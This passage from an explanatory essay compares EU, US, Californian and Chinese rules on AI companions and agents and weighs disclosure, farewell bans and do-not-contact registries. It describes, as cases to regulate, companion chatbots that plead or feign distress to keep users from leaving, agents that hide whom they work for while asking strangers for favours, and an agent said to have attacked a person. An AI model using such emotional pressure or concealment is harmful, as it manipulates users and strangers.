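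The measures are also part of a wider system of state control over what chatbots may say, including bans on content that threatens national security. Another country could adopt the exit rule without those other controls.

### Four requests under these rules

The four requests on which the philosophers' definitions of manipulation differed also show where the law stops applying. The table assumes that each machine does only what its column describes.

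| Rule | Delivery robot asks for a lift button | Companion says it will be hurt | Disclosed AI fundraiser phones | Agent hides its principal and asks a free favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | Only if significant harm is likely | No | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Already obvious | Must disclose AI, may still plead | Met | Must disclose AI, not the principal |
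| EU unfair-practices law | No | Possibly, if staying is a commercial decision | Usually not, for a charity | Rarely, unless tied to a sale |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | No | Probably, if it keeps pressing | Usually not, for a charity | Rarely, unless tied to a sale |
| US ban on unfair and deceptive practices | No | Possibly, as deception | Not the charity itself | Uncertain, as no purchase is involved |
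| US rules on AI voices | No | No | Often needs consent | Must identify the caller, by phone only |
| California's bot law | No | Rarely | No | No |
| California and New York companion laws | No | Notices only | No | No |
| China's interim measures | No | Yes, once the user asks to leave | No | No |
| **Remaining gap** | None that matters | Brief pleas to adults outside China | Scripts chosen because refusing is awkward | Written requests for free favours |

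The robot's column is nearly empty because the law forbids almost nothing it does. This is appropriate, since the robot openly asks for a few seconds of help, and banning such requests would protect nobody.

The gap in fundraising law is harder to close. The law can require callers to get consent, identify themselves and offer a way to opt out, but a charity that tests hundreds of scripts and keeps the one that is most awkward to refuse breaks none of these rules. A ban would have to depend on why the charity chose its words, which is hard to prove from a phone call.

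Most of these laws protect people as buyers, users or voters, which leaves a gap that the agent exploits when it hides its principal. The café's neighbour is in none of these groups. They are doing unpaid work for a company they have never heard of, and only the rules on phone calls would reliably ensure that they find out.

### Would disclosure be enough?

Legislators like disclosure because it costs little, leaves the product itself unchanged and is easy to check. It can also have a large effect. In one case, sales fell by about 80% when a chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine. If an agent would otherwise pass for human, disclosure may remove much of the courtesy people would have felt they owed it.

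Disclosure does much less about the companion, because its users already know that it is a machine and some feel obliged anyway. A reminder every three hours would also appear long after a chat as short as the ones with Jessie had ended. A notice beside the goodbye might work better, perhaps one saying that the app has ended the chat and no reply is needed.

Some people also overlook a label that is constantly in view, as happened with "Jessie (bot)". When an agent hides whom it works for, knowing that it is an AI is less useful than knowing who its principal is. Agents could be required to name their principals, but this would reduce privacy somewhat, and a sympathetic name could add to the pressure to comply. Disclosure therefore seems necessary for agents that contact strangers, but insufficient for companions.

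### Proposals that go further

One option is to ban machines from feigning distress. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, 2026, would impose a similar rule for minors. Article 14 would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a grey area between attachment and dependency that includes a bot that acts upset when a child leaves. Providers would have to predict when a design will create dependency, although harm may take months to emerge and the same design can affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

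The proposal would also stop these systems from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Memory makes a companion seem like someone who knows the user, which probably strengthens any sense of obligation. But Roeingh points out that a chatbot may miss a warning today if it has no record of the suicidal thoughts a user mentioned yesterday. He also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, where much of this behaviour comes from.

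A ban limited to farewells would be clearer and could cover adults. A rule about ending the chat, like China's, is a better model than a ban on expressing distress, provided it has an exception for users who may be about to harm themselves. A ban on distress would miss the hint of something left to say, which expresses no distress but delayed people about three times as long as the plea did. Companies would object to a farewell ban because some adults want a fictional character who begs them to stay. In the US they would also argue that the ban restricts speech, which is an unsettled question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech.

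Legislators can also keep children away from companion chatbots altogether. California's legislature passed a version of this in 2025, Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children, but not adults, companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm and other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors.

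The US Do Not Call Registry is the obvious model for a right to block all agents that contact strangers at once. People would register a phone number or address, and agents would have to check the list before making contact. People should feel almost no pressure to be polite when they refuse this way, because they do it once, in advance and to nobody in particular. But the phone registry exempts charities, political campaigns and surveys, which are the callers most likely to ask for favours. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission also advised against a similar registry for email, because the agency could not stop spammers from using the list to find working addresses.

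Anonymous operators would ignore such a list too, and the person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh came forward only by choice. A blanket block would also stop messages that people want. The list might work better as a setting that email and phone companies enforce for their customers, with a way to let particular agents through. But agents would then have to identify themselves in a form that software can read, whereas Article 50 requires them to tell people.
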